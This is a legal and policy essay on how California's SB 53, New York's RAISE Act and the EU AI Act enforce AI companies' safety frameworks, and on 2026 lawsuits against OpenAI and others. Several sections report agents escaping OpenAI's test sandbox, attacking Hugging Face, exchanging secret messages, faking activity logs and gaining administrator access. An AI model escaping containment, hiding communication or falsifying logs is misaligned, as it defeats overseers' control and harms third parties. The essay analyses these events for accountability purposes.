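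OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It said the clause required the extra safeguards only if a model had High cybersecurity risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company had given this reading in the safety report it published with the model. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

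Critics rejected both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the clause did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No court has decided which reading was right.

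California courts can interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the Midas Project's reading. But a framework isn't a contract, and courts hesitate to penalize anyone under a rule whose meaning was uncertain. That hesitation makes less sense when the defendant wrote the rule, because OpenAI could have revised the clause before it needed to rely on it. A company's interpretation also deserves little deference when the company publishes it alongside a model whose release depends on it.

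Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading, it would still have to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy, using tests that OpenAI considers imperfect. It could much more easily establish whether the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the model.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Under that ban, a court could have judged whether a company's precautions were good enough, whatever the company had promised in its framework. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced the bill's text with text modelled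 on California's law, and signed them in March 2026.

The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework on the same ten subjects as California's SB 53. They must describe "in detail" how they handle each one, a phrase that SB 53 lacks. This requirement might have helped the Midas Project, because a company that calls its own clause ambiguous would struggle to argue that the clause is detailed. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. However, CSIS notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

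Large developers will fund a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee the act. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department can make any rules it needs to implement the act, a power that California did not give its agency. The department's cybersecurity rules already require banks and insurers to have a chief information security officer who reports to the board at least once a year. A similar rule for AI companies would set a legal minimum for governance provisions. Companies would probably object that the department may only implement the act, not add duties to it. For now, New York, like California, judges only whether a company described its practices and followed them.

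Illinois requires outside evaluation, which California and New York leave optional. An outside evaluator could discover, before anyone is hurt, that a company is ignoring its framework, but how useful the evaluation is depends on how much access the company must give the evaluator.

### The European Union's test of adequacy

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties apply regardless of what a company has promised. The act presumes that a model is powerful enough to qualify if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models.

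The EU AI Act addresses frameworks through the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

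A signatory must write a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. It must define the level of risk it considers acceptable, justify that choice, and proceed with a model only if the risk is acceptable. At least once a year, it must assess whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is adequate. The company makes these judgments first, but the Commission can reject them.

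The code is also more specific about organization. Signatories must allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk:

- overseeing how the company assesses and reduces the risk
- managing the risk from particular models, including the response to incidents
- supporting and monitoring that work
- giving the board or another independent body assurance that the work is adequate

The code spreads these responsibilities across the board, the executives and the operational teams, and requires the company to give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements are the closest counterpart in AI regulation to the German duty to organize.

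Signatories also commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The code lists signs of one, such as leaders who explain the framework to staff, staff who can challenge decisions about risk, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys showing that employees feel able to raise concerns. Australian prosecutors rarely managed to prove a bad corporate culture after an offence, but a regulator that regularly saw this kind of evidence would have a better chance of noticing one beforehand. Some of the evidence can still be misleading, because a company can hold training sessions and run surveys while rewarding staff for finishing tests quickly.

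In California or New York, leaving the safety post vacant breaches the state's act only if the company promised in its framework to fill it. In the EU, a vacancy that left nobody overseeing systemic risk could count against a signatory to the code, even if it had never promised to employ a safety officer. The Commission would still have to connect the vacancy to a duty in the AI Act, because breaking the code is not itself an offence.

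| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Internal governance | Company describes its own practices | Company describes its own practices in detail | Code lists responsibilities to allocate |
| Must the promises be good enough? | No | No, unless new rules set a minimum | Yes |
| Who seeks or imposes penalties | Attorney general | Mainly the attorney general | European Commission |
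| Maximum penalty for breaches | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Whether victims can rely on a breach

The hospital in the hypothetical case could not collect the penalty under SB 53, and the RAISE Act expressly creates no private right of action. But both acts preserve rights and remedies under existing law, so the hospital could sue in negligence and try to use the breach as evidence. Neither act provides a safe harbour, so a company that kept all its commitments could still lose a negligence suit.

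In California, the hospital would also try to invoke section 669 of the state's Evidence Code. That section presumes that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute and thereby caused an injury of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, to someone the statute was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done. Under *Dillenbeck*, an internal safety rule is only evidence for the jury to weigh, but if section 669 applied, the rule would effectively set the standard of care, because breaking it would also violate SB 53.

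The hospital would have difficulty getting the company presumed negligent. SB 53 is about disasters that injure dozens of people or cost more than $1 billion, and one hospital's corrupted records fall far short of that. Legislators described the act's purpose as transparency and said safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", which suggests they saw due care as a separate matter. It would also be unfair to presume a company negligent for omitting a check that a less forthcoming rival could lawfully omit. A judge is more likely to admit the breach as evidence of negligence than to apply the presumption.

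The legislature also found that the major developers had already established the creation, use and publication of frameworks as an "industry best practice." A plaintiff could cite this against a company that wrote a framework and then ignored it, although the finding does not show that any particular precaution is customary.

Employees have the only express private claim in SB 53. A company must not retaliate against an employee responsible for handling serious safety risks who reports, with reasonable cause, that the company is violating the act, including by ignoring its own framework. If the employee proves that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A successful employee can recover legal fees. Late amendments to the bill removed this protection for contractors.

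German victims might argue that the AI Act is a protective statute under section 823(2) of the Civil Code. The act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights supports their case. But systemic risk is by definition large in scale, so a court could decide that Article 55 protects the public as a whole rather than individuals. If the article did protect individuals, businesses with purely financial losses might then have a claim in delict.

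### Enforcement by December 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in SB 53's incident reporting. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most of the act's categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

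California's act excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception. That is somewhat narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests when it says the act excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, and Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The state could have argued that this was reportable deception, though it would also have had to prove an increase in catastrophic risk.

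An incident that a company does not have to report can still result from a breach of its framework. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation of the hack, and California is also suing OpenAI. Investigators will need evidence that outsiders have not yet examined. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, studied the agents' behaviour over 18 days, but agreed at OpenAI's request not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Calvin said their report hardly discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures".

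Nobody has publicly reported a penalty under SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the act. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September could eventually make compliance easier to check. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for independent verification organizations and the other creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029. The audits they cover include assessments of a company's internal controls and processes.

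OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on August 21 to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development and to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Both would be minimum requirements that a company could not avoid by promising less.

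The proposal would also burden OpenAI's competitors. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warning of a regulatory "moat". Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway, and his concern is weaker if the new duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

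Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over their agents' escapes as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. That argument is weaker for OpenAI if any of the models involved was already on sale. OpenAI said publicly that the models used in the attack included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that Sol had already been released.

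The American statutes also face federal opposition. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override them. DWT considers the California and New York acts possible prime targets.

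An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. The administration needs an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. In September, Mission Local reported that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If federal law did preempt it, California could no longer fine a company for breaking its framework, but plaintiffs could still use the company's published promises as evidence in negligence cases unless Congress also overrode state tort law.

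## Lawsuits over how AI companies are organized

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. The title of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Both laws are much older than frontier AI and apply to all kinds of businesses. The case may show how far courts can judge an AI company's organization without a statute written for that purpose.

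### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models in a research environment that should have contained them. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on those models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

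OpenAI acknowledged the main events and Hugging Face published its own findings, as Hetzscholdt notes in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026). The dispute is about why the attack happened and whether OpenAI had told the truth about its precautions.

### What California alleges

Bonta explains the attack almost entirely in organizational terms. He rejects the idea of "rogue" AI systems and says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The duty to organize likewise concerns the people who arranged the test.

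The state alleges that the attack resulted from an internal culture "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources.

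The words "ignored or missed" cover two faults. Someone at OpenAI may have been reckless if employees saw the signs and carried on, but the fault is organizational if the signs appeared in records that nobody was assigned to read. The state does not have to choose between these explanations before it has seen the records.

Bonta adds that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He alleges that in one incident, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as a loss of control, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. But if several came before July, OpenAI will struggle to call the attack on Hugging Face a freak event.

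The state makes all of these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but may lack direct knowledge. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

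The point about other labs is a weak legal defence, because *The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to find a whole industry careless. It is stronger if OpenAI can show that no developer yet knows how to contain such agents reliably, but the state could then ask why OpenAI ran the tests.

### Two theories in one complaint

The complaint combines two theories. The first is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The second is that OpenAI was so badly organized that its research endangered other people, regardless of what it had told them.

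Suppose two companies test similar agents in equally leaky environments. One has falsely announced that its tests run under constant human oversight, and the other has announced nothing. The companies are equally badly organized, but only the first has deceived anyone.

Under the first theory, if OpenAI told the public that it followed certain internal policies, a breach of those policies helps to prove that the statement was misleading. Under the second theory, the same policies are evidence of which precautions OpenAI considered feasible.

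The allegation about culture is less directly useful. California's unfair competition and nuisance laws have no counterpart to Australia's rules on corporate culture, so proving that OpenAI valued growth over safety does not by itself help the state. The state can still use the culture to argue that the danger will continue, because a company that rewards speed over caution is likely to repeat its mistakes. That risk could justify an injunction, whereas one employee's mistake would give a court little reason to issue one.

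### How deception law enforces a promise

The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent, the state has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived. Unlike in an ordinary fraud case, it does not have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive them or that anyone lost money by believing OpenAI.

A judge therefore compares what the company said with what it did, without asking whether the promised precaution was good enough. A company that promises to inspect its test environments once a year, and does so, deceives nobody, even if a reasonable company would inspect them every day. If it instead promised daily inspections and carried them out every other day, it would be much safer but might be deceiving the public.

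This separation does not hold when the promise is a general assurance of quality. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it had "appropriate safeguards". To decide whether that was true, the judge has to decide what safeguards were appropriate, which is close to the question in a negligence case.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dealt with a similar promise in 2002. The drug company Eli Lilly ran an email reminder service for people taking its antidepressant Prozac and assured them that it protected their privacy. An employee then created a program that emailed all 669 subscribers and revealed their addresses to one another. The FTC charged Lilly with deception on the basis of organizational failures. It alleged that Lilly had not properly trained or supervised the employee, who had never created such a program before, and that nobody experienced had checked the work.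 Lilly settled and agreed to set up an information security program.

The FTC gets this power from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Under the unfairness test, the agency can challenge poor organization even if a company has promised nothing. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted that the test could cover weak computer security at the hotel group Wyndham.

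The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under section 5. It usually obtains an order first and seeks penalties if the company violates the order. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to reports that the agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, and that in October it demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

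California can seek penalties immediately, up to $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law, and the total depends on how a judge counts violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on more than 200,000 violations of this law and a related one on advertising. A deception claim could therefore cost an AI company far more than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

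OpenAI has two obvious defences. One is that its statements were too vague for anyone to rely on. Courts usually excuse general boasts such as "we take safety seriously", but a statement that staff monitor every test would be a good basis for a claim. The other is that it published its safety policies as a contribution to public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. Nike tried a similar argument after a campaigner sued it over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The case settled before trial, but the California Supreme Court had already held in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) that factual statements a company makes about its own operations to promote its products are commercial speech, and that the Unfair Competition Law applies if they are misleading.

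### Bad organization as a public nuisance

The second theory fits better under the law of public nuisance. In California, a nuisance is anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property so as to interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable. Because the state is suing to end a dangerous condition rather than compensate victims, the limits on recovering pure economic loss should matter much less than in a negligence case.

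State courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends beyond cases such as polluted rivers and blocked roads. In 2017 a California appeal court held three companies liable for a public nuisance for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, reasoning that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products.

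OpenAI's case is closer to the traditional examples than either of these, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own research, much as a chemical might leak from a factory's tank. So the state does not have to blame OpenAI for what a customer did with a product.

The harder element is the number of people affected. A series of intrusions into separate computer systems is not obviously one nuisance that affects many people at once. Bonta answers that any product or service that relies on a computer system or the internet could be at risk in a future incident. A court can act against a threatened nuisance, but it will want evidence that the threat is real and fairly likely to happen. The alleged 80 losses of control therefore matter more to the nuisance claim than to the deception claim.

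### How the other lawsuits use safety culture

Other plaintiffs sued OpenAI and its competitors earlier in 2026, and they rely on evidence about organization in different ways.

| Plaintiff and date | Main grounds | Evidence about the company | Main orders sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, November 16 | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Growth-first culture, broken internal policies, missed warnings | Changed practices, surrender of profits, penalties |
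| Four nonprofits, November 12 | Unfair competition, including public nuisance | Executives' warnings, escapes by agents | Freeze on more capable models |
| Eight states, October 14 | Deception and harm to users | Gap between safety claims and the chatbot's behaviour | Penalties, conditions on self-improving models |
| Florida, June 1 | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | Published safety claims, the chief executive's conduct | Outside oversight of new models |

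The nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies together in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm and that there is no reliable way to control their systems.

That argument is almost the opposite of one based on organizational fault. If no arrangement of staff and checks could make the research safe, there is no reasonable company to compare the defendants with, and it hardly matters whether they followed their safety frameworks. Hetzscholdt objects that the plaintiffs tend to treat an incomplete understanding of AI models as an inability to control them. People use aircraft and medicines that nobody can predict perfectly, because companies can test and monitor them. On that view, the case again depends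 on whether the defendants' tests and monitoring are adequate, which a court would have to decide separately for each company.

Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company illegally agreed to slow AI development. A promise that one company makes alone carries much less risk of such a claim than a joint promise.

Florida's suit against OpenAI draws on the company's published promises. The complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls, according to the University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). The Attorney General also wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "utter disregard for the risk to human life". The National Law Review's *Now Everyone Is Holding the Grenade* (2026) lists ten claims, including deceptive trade practices and gross negligence.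 If Florida proves that Altman knew of the dangers and ignored them, it will not need a theory of organizational fault to hold him liable.

The eight states filed separate complaints against OpenAI, but Bernard and Hendrix found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states share lawyers and that large parts of the complaints are identical. The complaints are therefore weaker evidence for their claims than eight independent investigations would be. The alleged harms resemble those in the states' earlier cases against Meta.

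Private injury suits come closest to ordinary negligence law. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself in 2025, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to launch before a Google event. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a man who became a danger to her, and that OpenAI's own automated safety system had detected the problem by August 2025. Both allegations concern how OpenAI was organized, specifically who could insist on more time for tests and who was responsible for acting on an alert.

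Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits in one day in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) described the legal theories in an earlier case as untested. That suit claimed, among other things, that ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence.

None of these cases has produced a reported decision on whether a frontier AI company is liable for defective organization. Florida's request for an injunction was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the nonprofits' case by November 13. No final judgment against OpenAI is known in the weeks since California sued.

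### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must file a registration statement describing its business and main risks. Anthropic amended its statement on November 10, 2026, and the nonprofits quoted it two days later. In the statement, Anthropic refers to "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" and warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the risk.

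This is an unusually direct admission that damages might not compensate the victims of a catastrophe. The warning helps the nonprofits argue for a court order to prevent the harm. But it does not show that a catastrophe is likely, because companies list remote dangers in these documents to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits.

The documents also allow a new group, investors, to sue over safety commitments. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood. They generally do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. If Anthropic described its safety procedures to investors and did not follow them, the investors could seek damages for the resulting fall in the share price.

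In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can make a company liable if it misleads investors by leaving out important facts about how the company formed that opinion. As under SB 53, a company's honest belief that it follows its safety framework might therefore not protect it if nobody had checked.

Results in earlier cases depended on how specific the company's statements were. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors alleged that the company had praised its safety record while breaking safety rules. A judge let their case proceed, and the case settled for $265 million. In 2019, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the health insurer Cigna, ruling that the company's statements about its compliance policies were too generic for investors to rely on.

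Investors' claims are a poor substitute for victims' claims because the money goes to shareholders. If an Anthropic AI agent destroyed a hospital's records and the company's share price did not move, investors would have no loss to claim.

### Who has standing to sue

Standing is the right to bring a particular claim. Bonta has it because the Unfair Competition Law allows him, as attorney general, to sue without showing that the state or anyone else has lost money.

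In 2004, California voters limited private suits of this kind to plaintiffs who have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI, Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had used staff time to respond to a health insurer's policy. The association had to show that it was responding to a threat to its mission and that the cost was separate from the cost of suing.

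The choice of a state court therefore mattered. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that an organization cannot create standing in federal court just by spending money to oppose a defendant's conduct. A federal plaintiff who fears a future disaster must also show that the injury is imminent. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* cites lawyers who doubt that anyone can sue over an existential risk before the harm occurs.

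Hugging Face would have had the easiest case, because agents broke into its servers, but it chose to work with OpenAI. Victims with a clear injury may prefer compensation or a commercial relationship to a judgment, so public officials may have to bring the cases that establish what good organization requires.

### From structure to harm

California doesn't have to prove causation for its deception claim, because the misleading statement is itself the violation, even if the same attack would have happened had OpenAI said nothing. For the nuisance claim, the state has to show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in creating the danger. A private victim suing for negligence has to show that a particular defect in the organization caused a particular injury.

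The alleged defects at OpenAI differ in how closely they are causally connected to the attack. A flawed test environment is very closely connected, since the agents got out of it. The missed warnings are also closely connected if the state's timeline is right. If agents had been escaping for weeks, an employee who was watching for this and had authority to stop the tests could have prevented the attack in July. The state would have to establish what the warnings were, where they appeared and whether they looked alarming at the time. OpenAI could reply that they were a few lines among an enormous number of routine records and stand out only in hindsight.

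Culture is the most remote cause. Many companies care about growth and harm no one, so a plaintiff has to link the culture to a particular decision. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators concluded that NASA's organizational culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam that damaged the wing. They cited particular decisions, such as managers turning down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. A lawyer suing an AI company would look for similar evidence, perhaps a message in which a manager refused to delay a test because of a launch date.

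Causation is harder to prove when a person commits the final act. Relatives of people killed in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped or encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Neither defence fits the attack on Hugging Face well, because no customer or criminal acted between OpenAI's test and the intrusion.

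Organizational evidence can help plaintiffs where product liability does not. According to a National Law Review article on the California injury cases, developers may argue that nobody can trace a chatbot's answer to a specific piece of programming, which makes a design defect difficult to identify. A plaintiff who claims that the company ignored an alert has to show who received it, what a reasonable company would have done in response, and that this response would have prevented the injury, but doesn't have to explain why the model produced a particular sentence.

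### Getting the internal documents

The defendant holds nearly all of this evidence. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI before he sued, and he alleges that it responded with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. He also accuses the company of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so. Fifteen states had also joined a coalition demanding transparency from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

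The lawsuit gives the state stronger tools. In discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, the state can demand internal messages and test records and question employees under oath. A judge can punish a party that refuses. Private plaintiffs get the same powers once their case is under way, but they often have to sue with little evidence. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), filed within days of the complaint, asked for expedited discovery as well as the restraining order.

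Companies can withhold confidential legal advice and documents that they prepared for litigation. This protection can cover an internal investigation if lawyers directed it. But after a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the threat of lawsuits. AI companies that promise in their frameworks to investigate every serious incident may face the same argument.

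California law also prevents plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence or other culpable conduct. Without this rule, a company would have a reason to delay improvements until the lawsuit was over. Under the rule, the safeguards that OpenAI added after July are poor evidence that its earlier ones were inadequate.

A judge rather than a jury will probably weigh any evidence the state obtains, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury trial under the Unfair Competition Law. Rules about what evidence a jury may see will matter more in the private injury cases.

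### Orders that a court can supervise

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from the ones he considers risky. An injunction has to be clear enough for the company to know what it must do and for a judge to decide later whether it obeyed. An order to "prioritize safety over growth" would be too vague for either.

The FTC ordered LabMD, a medical laboratory whose patient data had leaked, to set up a reasonably designed security programme. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck the order down because it did not specify what a reasonable programme had to contain. A court could have similar trouble enforcing an order to follow a safety framework that requires only "sufficient" safeguards.

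Some of the orders that other plaintiffs want would be very difficult to supervise. The eight states ask courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, but researchers have no accepted test for that. The nonprofits want to ban the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best ones they had on November 12, 2026. A new model may be better than an old one at chemistry and worse at writing, so the judge would need some way to decide which is more capable. Hetzscholdt considers the plaintiffs' evidence of danger persuasive but this injunction much harder to justify.

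Florida's request is more practical. The state asked a state court in September to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan reports in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). A judge could make that workable by naming the outside overseer and specifying its powers. OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training of its most capable models, but the motion did not cause the pause. By OpenAI's account, the pause began on September 20, eight days before Florida filed, and ended on October 1.

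Injunctions are well suited to enforcing governance provisions. A court could order OpenAI to assign a named person to watch every high-risk test, give that person authority to stop it, and report each escape to the attorney general within a fixed time. The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook is a precedent for such orders. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty for breaking an earlier order and had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, appoint compliance officers, and have its chief executive certify compliance every quarter. But Facebook agreed to those terms, and a judge who imposed similar ones after a trial would have to explain how each one addressed the violation.

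OpenAI has already made California a promise of this sort. Bonta approved the company's restructuring in 2025 after it signed a binding agreement with security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). One commitment was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. If the committee reviewed the experimental models before the July tests, its records could show what OpenAI knew about the danger. If it did not, the state may have a claim under the agreement, provided the commitment covers models still in testing.

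## How liability changes what companies promise

California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's assurances about its safeguards. Lawyers at other frontier companies will read their safety frameworks with that case in mind, and some will want to rewrite them. If they remove most of the definite commitments, courts and regulators will have little left to enforce.

### What a cautious lawyer would change

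Suppose a draft framework promises that an engineer will confirm, after every change, that test environments are still closed. A lawyer who cared only about liability could suggest several edits:

- make the sentence vaguer, by promising "appropriate steps" to contain models under test
- promise less, such as one inspection a year
- move the promise to a separate document of goals, and keep only the minimum in the document the law requires
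- promise procedure and records, for example a committee that reviews containment every quarter and keeps minutes
- copy the wording of a competitor whose framework has already survived a lawsuit

A customer or regulator learns almost nothing from the vague version, but can at least learn from the modest one how often the company inspects. Moving ambitious goals to a separate document does little harm if readers understand that they are not binding. More procedure may improve safety, although a committee can meet every quarter and still miss an open connection. Its minutes also put the company at risk, because they may later prove that someone raised the problem and nobody acted. If most companies copy the same weak sentence, a defendant can present it as the industry custom, and a plaintiff then has to persuade the court that the custom itself is careless.

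### Reasons to promise more

A hospital choosing between two AI agents may prefer the company that promises to inspect its test environments, and engineers may prefer to work there. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) cites research arguing that companies use an appearance of legitimacy to attract and keep employees, customers and investors. An insurer could ask for written controls before it covers an AI company, much as property insurers ask about sprinklers. A vague framework could also breach New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" from January 2027, and it could already fall short of the EU's code.

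A strong framework can also help in court, because a company that wrote down a sensible procedure and followed it can show that it took care. Italy's Decree 231, the British offences of failing to prevent bribery and fraud, and the American sentencing guidelines all reward companies for doing so. Similarly, the US Supreme Court held in *Kolstad* (1999) that an employer can avoid punitive damages for discrimination by its managers if it made good-faith efforts to comply with the law. Some employers have since met that test by citing their written policies and training.

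Most of these rewards go to companies that look careful. A customer who cannot inspect the test environments pays for the promise whether or not the company keeps it. Liability is one of the few things that make it expensive for a company to make a promise it doesn't intend to keep.

### A numerical example

Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of a lapse in containment. A lapse leads to harm 20% of the time, and the damages are $500 million. The expected harm is

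0.10 × 0.20 × $500 million = $10 million a year.

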